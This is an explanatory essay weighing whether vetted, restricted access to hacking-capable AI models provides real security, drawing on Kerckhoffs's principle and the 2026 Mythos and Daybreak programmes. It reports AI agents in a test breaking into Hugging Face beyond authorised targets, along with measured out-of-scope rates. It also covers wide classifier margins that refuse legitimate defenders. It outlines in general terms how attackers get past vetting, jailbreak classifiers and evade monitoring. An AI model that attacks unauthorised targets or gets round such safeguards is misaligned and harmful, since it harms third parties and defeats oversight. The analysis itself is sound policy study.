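# Does restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities provide real security?

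## What is restricted, and what would count as security

Under restricted access, a developer offers an AI capability only through a service it runs, to users it has approved and whose use it monitors. Developers mainly restrict the ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A model that does this well can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it, so the developer has to choose its customers. The question is whether that choice makes the hospital safer.

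Opinion split as soon as a company restricted access to a model on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only about 50 organisations use it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, disagreed in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, calling the approach "excessive and likely counterproductive to security goals in the long run". The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using the words "secrecy" and "security" for several different things.

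### The basic terms

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and modify it. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the file, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can therefore read requests, refuse them, or close a customer's account. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download. Once someone has downloaded it, the developer can't take it back, and only the user sees the requests.

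The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one. One way to shorten it is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. For a long time, writing an exploit took experts a lot of work, and that difficulty protected people. Attackers historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made exploits easier to write. It turned a set of flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship model had managed two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

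A developer that hosts a model can also filter its inputs and outputs. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and blocks those that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) uses "narrow" for a jailbreak that draws out some information in specific circumstances.

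Companies both filter requests and vet users. In June 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, with protections that block some risky requests about hacking and biology and pass them to an older model. It kept Mythos 5, from the same class of models, for approved users. OpenAI gave vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Axios called this shared strategy "selective access" in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that in 2019, when the worry was disinformation, OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with chosen partners first.

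On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme for its approved users. OpenAI ran a parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Within weeks, at least one group had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. On June 2, the White House published an executive order on early government access to new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch both off, and by July 1 Fable 5 was back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

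### Three things that "secrecy" can mean

Secrecy here means withholding something altogether, and a developer has at least three things to withhold.

One thing that can be restricted is the model itself. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic gave a "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for keeping the model from general release. Restricted access is a partial form of withholding, in which approved users get answers but no one outside the company gets the model file.

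Another thing that can be restricted is what the model has discovered, such as a list of unrepaired flaws in a browser. Security researchers customarily handle such lists through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets time to write a repair, and the flaws are published after a delay. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that security specialists widely believe disclosure should come in such stages and eventually be public.

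A developer can also hide how its safeguards work, for example what a classifier detects or which patterns of use set off an alarm.

A company can impose one kind of restriction without the others. It could publish the full design of its classifiers and still guard the weights, or sell a model to everybody while keeping a list of flaws secret. The distinction matters because an argument against one kind of secrecy often fails against another. For instance, secrecy about a flaw normally ends once a fix is released, while secrecy about a model has no natural end.

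### Kerckhoffs and security through obscurity

Specialists distrusted hidden designs long before computers existed. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs publicly picked the most admired locks in London. Some people feared that exposing weak locks would teach burglars how to pick them, but Hobbs answered that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, made the classic statement in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883. He complained that the French army trusted ciphers that a practised reader could break in an hour. He described a coded telegram that reached the war ministry one Sunday, when the official who handled such messages was away. An officer without the key read it within hours.

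Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. By "secret" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and devices, not the key. A codebook that many officers carry is at risk whenever any of them fights. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

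Later writers shortened this to the principle that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe think that readers often forget the other requirement, that the key be easy to replace.

That partly explains why a password is a legitimate secret and a hidden design is a weak one. A password is short, few people need to know it, and its owner can change it in a minute after a leak. A design is in every copy of the product, and replacing it can take years. A password's strength is also easier to calculate. Twelve random lower-case letters allow 26^12 combinations, about 9.5 × 10^16, and a machine trying a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Four letters allow 456,976, which would take the same machine under half a second. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote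 that one can calculate the odds of an adversary guessing a random key, but not the odds of the adversary guessing an algorithm. His comment appears beneath *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University.

"Security through obscurity" is the usual, pejorative name for relying on a hidden design. The criticism can go too far, since hiding a well-built system does make an attacker's work harder, as Hall and colleagues concede. But it is a mistake to make hiding the main protection. Hiding a design also keeps out the reviewers who would have found its mistakes. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that became public without outsiders finding flaws in it.

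### Why restricted access fits the old rule badly

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is a poor basis for criticising Project Glasswing. Kerckhoffs was advising cipher owners about their own ciphers. Mythos Preview is not part of a hospital's defences. It is a tool that can be used to break through them, and a principle about designing defences does not settle who may have access to such tools.

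Schneier's example of missile guidance is a closer parallel. He argues that publishing a design is worthwhile when a community can evaluate it and others on the same side can use what they learn to build better systems. Missile guidance fails the second condition. Few friends could use the algorithms and several enemies could, so he thought the government was right to keep them classified. A model that writes exploits can also damage a target, but many more friends could use it. Anthropic says that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. Nearly everyone who runs software could benefit from that. Withholding the model from all of them would deprive defenders of a large benefit, and approving users one at a time is an attempt to avoid that loss.

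The withheld model is also a poor secret compared with a key. A developer can cancel a stolen login in seconds, as with a password. Stolen weights are more like a captured codebook, but an army can replace its codebook, while a thief's copy of a model keeps working. A rival can also train a model with the same abilities without stealing anything, a risk that has no equivalent with passwords.

Kerckhoffs's principle does apply to the hospital. Its software almost certainly contains flaws that no attacker has found yet, and in practice it relies on that. CERIAS wrote in 2008 that most systems in use have security through obscurity, "and it works", because a flaw unknown to attackers does no harm for the time being. Keeping a powerful flaw-finder away from attackers prolongs this condition but does not remove the flaws. Hall and colleagues insist that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not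 the particular attack that somebody published, so secrecy does not stop the next person from finding it. They also quote the mathematician Claude Shannon's version of the principle: "The enemy knows the system being used." A hospital that took this seriously in 2026 would plan for attackers who have the model too.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies directly to the safeguards around a model, such as classifiers, because the defender designs them. If a classifier works only while its criteria are secret, it has the same weakness as a secret codebook, and its owner should expect attackers to learn what it looks for.

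### Controls, architectures and four things a safeguard can do

A control is one safeguard that lowers a risk, while an architecture is a design that limits the damage when any one safeguard fails. The lock on a shop door is a control. If the owner also takes the day's cash to the bank every evening, the shop has an architecture, because a burglar will find little cash even if someone forgets to lock the door. CERIAS recommends the same approach for software, with several levels of protection built in from the start so that the owner can tolerate a flaw, even a publicly known one, until it is repaired.

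User vetting and safety classifiers are controls. Isolation, which means placing a system so that it can reach, and be reached by, only what its task requires, is part of architecture. A safeguard of either kind is an auditable control if it leaves records that let someone other than its operator check that it worked. For example, a lock is auditable if it keeps a tamper-proof log of every opening and someone other than the locksmith can read the log.

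A safeguard can prevent an attack, make it harder, delay it, or detect it. Hobbs opened both of the famous locks of 1851, so neither could prevent an attack. Joseph Bramah's lock took him about 51 hours spread over 16 days, which is a lot of work and a long delay for a burglar with one night. Jeremiah Chubb's lock jammed when a picker lifted a lever too high, so the owner learned of the attempt.

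Anthropic does not claim to prevent all jailbreaks of Fable 5 either. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model wholly resistant to them. It aims to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce", to keep other jailbreaks narrow, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks that succeed. To support that monitoring, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which customers dislike. A fair test of these safeguards has to measure how much harder they make jailbreaking and how well they detect successful attacks.

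How difficult a safeguard is to break depends on the attacker. A jailbreak that takes an expert team several weeks is out of reach for an amateur but routine for an intelligence service. Detecting a breach is useful only to the extent that the developer can respond to it. On a hosted service, the developer can respond quickly by closing the account, but that may not help if the exploit has already spread beyond the developer's control.

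Delay causes the most argument because supporters of restricted access chiefly promise it. Just Security, which is sympathetic to Project Glasswing, concedes that restricting release "only buys time". In 1883, Kerckhoffs answered a similar claim by some authorities that a cipher need resist for only three or four hours, since orders in war are out of date by then. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key, so the cipher delays the enemy only once. Both objections apply to software. A hospital may run the same program for years, and an exploit that works against one copy will usually work against every unpatched copy.

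## The case for restricting access

Supporters of restricted access worked out their main argument four years before Mythos Preview, when people worried more about automated disinformation than about exploits. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer who keeps them on its own servers can let people use the model in limited ways without giving them the file.

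Publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They released the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues more generally that there is no "sweet spot" where people know enough to do good with a technology but too little to do harm, and people can also pass on what they know.

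A developer that hosts its model can draw finer distinctions between uses. When OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, it treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case. It could watch how customers used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. The staged release of GPT-2, which RUSI mentions as a forerunner, is a weaker precedent. OpenAI released smaller versions of that model as files, with nothing to stop people from modifying them, so Shevlane does not count it as structured access.

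A developer that sets rules for using a model also has to prevent customers from modifying or copying it, because a customer who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards. On a hosted service, the developer does this by guarding the weights and limiting how many questions each customer can ask, since copying a model through distillation takes a great many answers.

An obvious objection to restricting access, which the Stimson Center put in its title, is that it gives the developer a lot of power. Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules for access, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He adds that publishing a model does not really share out power, because it lets everyone use the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The first reply depends on governments stepping in. By late 2026 the US government had partly done so, and it now helps review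 applications for Anthropic's most sensitive tier. But Anthropic keeps the final word, and the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program* let it narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Favouring defenders on purpose

Shevlane was mostly concerned with preventing harm. Under differential access, a 2025 proposal, developers would go further and deliberately give defenders an advantage. Its advocates complain that developers usually ask what an attacker could do with a capability and rarely ask which defenders could use it safely. If a developer refuses everyone, attackers can still steal a model, build their own, or use a slightly less capable open-weight one, while a defender such as a hospital has no access. The restriction has then made the hospital less safe.

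The proposal has three levels. For low-risk capabilities, developers should promote access, if necessary by paying for it. For riskier ones, they should manage access with identity checks and permissions that vary by customer. For the most dangerous, they should deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. A customer's access depends on how securely it could handle a powerful model and on how many other people rely on it. A large software supplier scores well on both. A small water utility is critical but may have nobody who can run the model, so access alone would achieve little. Such a utility can benefit even at the strictest level, because the government or the developer could run the model itself, attack the utility's systems with permission, and hand over a list of weaknesses.

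Both leading companies promote access as well as restricting it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits when it launched Project Glasswing. It later added $35 million for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers on its Enterprise plans can also have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security.

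### What an attacker has to get past

A criminal who wants to use one of these models to hack a hospital must first get past an identity check. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Firms that want to do offensive testing have to prove more. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A criminal who could once have signed up with an invented email address now has to buy a stolen identity or spend a year running a plausible company.

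Taking over an approved customer's account is probably easier, so the developers also set rules for account security. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and makes customers replace their API keys, the codes that let software log in, at least every seven days. A stolen key therefore works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

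A criminal who breaks into an account gets only that account's permissions. Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, and testing power grids or interbank payment systems requires Specialized Access. No tier allows extortion, mass destruction of data, or physical damage.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied, at different access tiers, with requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of the requests. The same model completed 2.0 percent for customers of Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only in the offensive tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. So a thief with a stolen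 Blue account would get very little of this work just by asking. However, the test did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI also removes its system-level filters for Blue customers, so a jailbreak would mainly have to defeat the model's own trained refusals.

On the general service, the criminal also needs a jailbreak to get past the safety classifiers. Finding one takes work and is risky on a hosted service, because every failed attempt goes through the developer's machines.

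Some misuse shows up only over time. A single request to test a server for a known flaw looks the same whether it comes from the hospital's own tester or from an intruder, but weeks of requests about the networks of unrelated hospitals look more suspicious. To spot such patterns, Anthropic keeps customers' data and by default has people review the warnings its automated systems raise. To avoid detection, a criminal has to work slowly, imitate a normal customer, or spread the job over several accounts, each of which needs its own identity. This monitoring is weaker for organisations with an exemption, which can use the programme without any data retention.

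The last step is a ban, and how much it sets the attacker back depends on the first step, registration. A banned user can return within minutes if registering takes only an email address, but loses something valuable if it took a stolen passport or a year-old company.

A developer that hosts a model can also change or recall the whole model, which Shevlane thought was one of the main advantages of hosting. Anthropic had to recall two models in June 2026, when the US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including defenders. This was a very blunt measure, but it would have been impossible if the model files had been published. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the jailbreak that had prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying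 Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Users got the new protection when Fable 5 came back, without having to install anything.

Anthropic relies on the layers in combination. If three layers each independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand would get through. In practice the layers are not independent. Someone who takes over a professional tester's account gets past the identity check, inherits the tester's permissions, and faces relaxed classifiers, which leaves only monitoring and the ban. That is a good reason for Anthropic's stricter rules in the upper tiers, where organisations must also run background checks on staff, control the devices they use, and limit outbound network traffic.

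### One model sold as two products

Anthropic restricted access to all of Mythos Preview, but with its successor it tried to restrict only the dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has more safeguards, the strongest Anthropic had ever applied. A novelist or an accountant can therefore use the model's other abilities without a background check. But the model underlying this publicly sold product can still write exploits, so Fable 5 depends on its safeguards to prevent the misuse that vetting is meant to prevent with Mythos 5.

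Anthropic handles this with what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic also sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

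The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier misjudges as only slightly suspicious. It also gives Anthropic room for error when a jailbreak works, because a weak jailbreak may get the user only into the band of harmless requests. Anthropic counts the jailbreak that prompted the June order among these weak ones, since less capable models could do the same tasks.

The margin also blocks legitimate requests from ordinary users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the margin blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The developer then turns away about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Anthropic knew this would be frustrating and accepted it in order to make a general release. The classifier it added in June made the problem worse, because it flags more routine coding and debugging. Security professionals are affected most, since their normal work looks like an attack.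 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. So a developer that wants a wide margin for the public needs a separate route for professionals.

The timing of the Fable 5 release is a little awkward for this case. When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing at the start of June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing such models widely would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. It put Fable 5 on sale a week later. Although the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, and US government testers later agreed, by Anthropic's account, that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, a week is a short time to go from lacking the necessary safeguards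 to having sufficient ones.

### From Glasswing to Daybreak

Project Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had picked. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target anywhere. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that runs Windows can install the fix without having access to the model.

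That reasoning works less well for organisations with their own unusual equipment, and Anthropic soon expanded access. On June 2 it added 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, to the original 50 or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October it made Project Glasswing part of a larger scheme that security professionals can apply to join. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest, Specialized Access.

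OpenAI took applications for access from the start. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to security professionals who passed its checks. In May it launched Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as more open than Anthropic's approach, though "still carefully gated". The Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak Access, and its tiers are Blue and Red.

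OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In August it delayed its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. It released Astra in September with a cybersecurity rating of Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous capabilities. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, with the same rating. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was rated only High. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because of concerns that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

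Vetting customers does not help if the model attacks something the customer never authorised. OpenAI's models did roughly that in July, when agents in a test environment broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher sets. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test that gave the model a hard assignment alongside easy targets it was not supposed to touch. Without safety instructions, it went outside its permitted targets in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the model broadly comparable to Astra, except that it did better on long tasks with many steps. If that is right, much of what a vetted customer gets is permission to use abilities that the general model already has,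 as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

By autumn the two companies' admission rules had become fairly similar.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for individuals and organisations |
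| Most sensitive use | Specialized Access, for organisations only, up to 25 users, with US government involvement in the review | GPT-6 Cyber, at first for selected Red customers |
| Account security | Multi-factor authentication and weekly key changes, with stricter rules from December 15, 2026 | Hardware security keys for individual accounts since September 1, 2026 |

The biggest difference is that individuals, such as freelance researchers, can apply for OpenAI's offensive tier but not for Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule keeps out some people who are good at finding flaws, but it gives the company an employer to hold responsible. Anthropic has also published detailed lists of the evidence it wants, while OpenAI describes its checks more generally as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use, and legal attestations. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts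 API requests only from networks it has approved, so a stolen login is of little use elsewhere.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability or force the customer to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for a client, who may receive a finished report but may not prompt the model. Without these limits on resale, one approved firm could give anyone access.

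Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Two days leaves little time for investigation, but that seems reasonable for a tier with limited permissions, because a slower check would mostly delay honest defenders.

### Friction and a head start

The companies agree with their critics that attackers will eventually get equivalent tools, and none promises to keep these capabilities from them for good. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Glasswing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Two months later, in a statement quoted by the trade publication IDM, it said, "Cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner." OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" in which defenders can prepare, and wants them to have its models before attackers use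 AI on a large scale.

Proponents claim that restricting access improves security in two ways. First, identity checks, classifiers and bans make each attack that uses the best models slower, more expensive and easier to notice. This should stop many amateurs and hinder professionals, and it does not have to stop an intelligence service to be worthwhile. Second, approved defenders get each new capability before attackers do, which gives them time to repair their systems.

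Kerckhoffs's complaint about ciphers that hold for only a few hours applies only partly to the head start. An intercepted message stays the same while the enemy works on it, so delay only postpones the reading, but defenders can change software during the delay. If the hospital installs a repair before attackers obtain a model that finds the flaw, they can't exploit it. Developers can also renew the head start with each generation of models, as Google did in September 2026 when it offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

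Whether the hospital benefits then depends largely on whether it can install repairs before attackers get an equally good model. Suppose the hospital's supplier needs three months to find and repair a flaw, and the hospital needs four more to install the repair. If attackers get the model eight months after the vetted defenders, the hospital is safe from that flaw with a month to spare. If they get it after five months, they have two months to exploit the flaw.

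## The case that restricted access is not security

Sceptics reject the assumption behind that timetable, which is that attackers have to wait for the restricted model or something equally good. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable attackers can get the same abilities by other routes, such as a stolen account, a downloadable model or a system they build themselves.
2. A restriction on access therefore binds mainly the people who obey rules.
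3. Defenders lose more from the restriction than attackers do.
4. A safeguard that fails when one credential leaks cannot be what a system's safety rests on.

The claims about attackers' routes, whom the rule binds and who loses more are factual, so evidence could disprove any of them. The claim about leaked credentials is a judgement about design. People who hold it think it is bad planning to depend on credentials never leaking, so a low rate of leaks would not refute them.

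Sceptics draw two different conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that restricting access is useless or harmful. A sceptic who holds it has to show either that attackers lose almost nothing from the restriction or that defenders lose more than attackers do. The weak conclusion is that restricting access is a useful control but not something to build a security design on, so a hospital should plan as if attackers already had the model. This conclusion needs only the design judgement and a realistic chance of a leak, so it would hold even if the restriction did defenders no harm.

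### Other routes, and who obeys the rule

Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set out why access controls fail. Its argument concerns a technically skilled attacker who wants money, has no state backing and mainly lacks labour. Such an attacker can avoid a provider's rules by using an open-weight model, a leaked copy of a closed one, or an equivalent that someone else has built. Schneier (2026), in *April 2026 Archives*, likewise expects companies' monitoring to become "increasingly irrelevant" as people run powerful models on their own machines.

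Supporters of restriction already expect the capability to spread, so the existence of other routes to it weakens their case only if those routes are now about as good as the restricted model.

The usual evidence that similar capabilities are already widely available comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its chief scientist, Fort, reported that small open models could recover much of Anthropic's published analysis once they were shown the relevant code. Fort divides the work into several jobs: scanning a large codebase, spotting the flaw, weeding out false alarms, writing the repair and, sometimes, building an exploit. The best model differs from job to job, so Fort thinks the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model. But Fort allows that inventive exploits may still need a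 leading model, and argues that defenders seldom need such exploits. Attackers do need them, so Fort's argument is better support for the claim that defenders can manage without Mythos than for the claim that attackers can.

Restricting access can stop amateur criminals even if professionals have other routes. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not", but that is true of only some attackers. Suppose 1,000 criminals would misuse a model on open sale, and 100 are professionals with other routes while 900 are amateurs with none. If each professional hits fifty victims and each amateur would have hit one, shutting out the amateurs prevents 900 of 5,900 attacks, or about 15 percent.

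A strong model would change those proportions. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, and Schneier points out that automated exploitation gives unskilled attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. If an amateur with the model could also hit fifty victims, the same restriction would prevent 45,000 of 50,000 attacks, or 90 percent. The more dangerous automated hacking seems to sceptics, the more reason they have to keep amateurs away from it, unless amateurs can download an equivalent model.

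### Who loses more

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Saxe makes the fullest case that restricting access hurts defenders more than attackers. Saxe objects to the ban, and also to tighter rules on releases, more guardrails and passing hacking questions to weaker models.

When Saxe's employers hired testers to break into their networks, the testers usually succeeded. Saxe infers that attackers can already get in when they choose, so a larger supply of undiscovered flaws adds little to what they can do. If attackers had been short of such flaws, AI tools should by now have caused a surge in breaches, and Saxe sees none. Defenders, by contrast, are short of labour, with years of neglected problems and time to fix only the most obvious. A company might eventually have a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, finding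 and fixing bugs and correcting badly configured systems. Someone has to build those agents first, and Saxe wants the builders to include engineers in thousands of companies, open-source enthusiasts and graduate students, all of whom need access to the best models.

The lack of a surge in breaches is weaker evidence against restriction than it seems. Developers were restricting their strongest hacking models during much of the period, so supporters of restriction would also have predicted no surge. Another objection is that many intrusions go unseen, but Saxe replies that a real wave would also have raised the number that people do see.

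Saxe also appeals to history. Governments tried to limit strong encryption in the 1990s, and people later raised similar concerns about Metasploit (a toolkit of ready-made exploits), Kali Linux (an operating system packed with hacking tools) and fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes). Saxe says that each time, these tools turned out to help defenders more than attackers. The precedents are relevant but imperfect, because Metasploit mostly packages attacks on flaws that are already public, while Mythos Preview found new flaws and turned them into exploits without expert guidance.

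Saxe's argument also conflicts with Fort's. If cheap models can find most flaws, a hospital's software supplier loses little when Anthropic denies it access to Mythos. But if finding flaws requires the best models, attackers without them are at a real disadvantage. A sceptic can still combine the two arguments by saying that the harm comes from the safeguards on general models, which block honest defenders' requests, and not from the lack of Mythos.

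Supporters of restriction have a good reply, based partly on Schneier's point that AI can find flaws to fix more easily than it can find flaws and turn them into attacks. A rule that allowed flaw-finding but withheld exploit-writing would therefore hinder attackers more than defenders. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the jailbreak behind the June shutdown let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Security teams routinely use these to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw no way to block them without making the model less useful to defenders.

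The choice of who gets access can also leave out some defenders. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier and David Lie worry about software unlike most of what the model saw in training, such as the firmware in medical devices. Mythos probably finds fewer flaws in such software on its own, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge it lacks. Anthropic's first partners mostly maintained widely used software, so their access did little to protect a hospital's infusion pumps. Schneier and Lie wanted access for specialists in such equipment, which is an argument for approving more people, not for dropping the approval requirement. Anthropic has since moved somewhat in that direction.

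The Stimson Center also argues that restricting models diverts money and political attention from repairing systems. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps defend American networks. The proposal shows that the government neglected defence while tightening access, but not that tightening access caused the neglect. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for defensive work alongside their restrictions.

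### Who holds which conclusion

Almost no one holds the strong conclusion without conditions. Saxe comes closest, but he writes that "there may well come a day" when locking down a leading model makes sense, and promises to say so if the evidence changes. Capdevielle said flatly that restricting access to advanced AI does not reduce cyber risk. He was responding to the US government's June order, as were the nearly 150 security leaders who signed an open letter that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised against it. The order cut off vetted defenders along with everyone else, so a person could sign the letter and still approve of vetting. The Stimson Center thinks restriction does harm in the long run, but concedes that a temporary one "may have been the right choice" for Mythos.

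Zhuo and colleagues hold the weak conclusion, although their title might suggest otherwise. They would test every version of an attacking agent and assign it to a release tier based on its ability. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks cut off from the internet. They would have as few permissions as possible, and tamper-evident logs would record their every action. Developers would use the results to train and release agents that can only defend. Keeping attacking agents on simulated networks is stricter than Project Glasswing, whose members can run Mythos on their own real code. Zhuo and colleagues would still limit who may use the strongest agents, but they rely mainly on the isolated environment.

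Schneier and Lie say that Anthropic appears to be trying to act responsibly, and they ask for independent audits, published performance figures and wider access for researchers. Schneier also recommends putting restrictive layers around equipment that nobody can patch, so that a thermostat or an industrial controller cannot communicate freely over the internet. Fort's main complaint is narrower, that Anthropic overstates how exclusive the capability is. Fort calls the company's results real and its mission a shared one.

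Some of these critics have commercial interests. AISLE sells Snapshot, a scanner that customers run on their own premises, and claims that it is ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos (The Next Web, *Avast’s former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day*, 2026). The company also uses its argument against depending on another firm's model to sell its product. Schneier has a connection with AISLE too, which co-hosted an event in Prague in June 2026 where he spoke with one of its founders (Bouček, *Bruce Schneier*, 2026). He wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results. That goes further than Fort, who had said explicitly that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaws from start to finish.

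Anthropic also has something to sell. Schneier suspects that it made "a virtue out of necessity", because Mythos was very expensive to run and the company seemed to lack the computing capacity for a general release. Either side could still be right, but their commercial interests are a reason to prefer tests by people who sell neither product.

### A lock that can be picked

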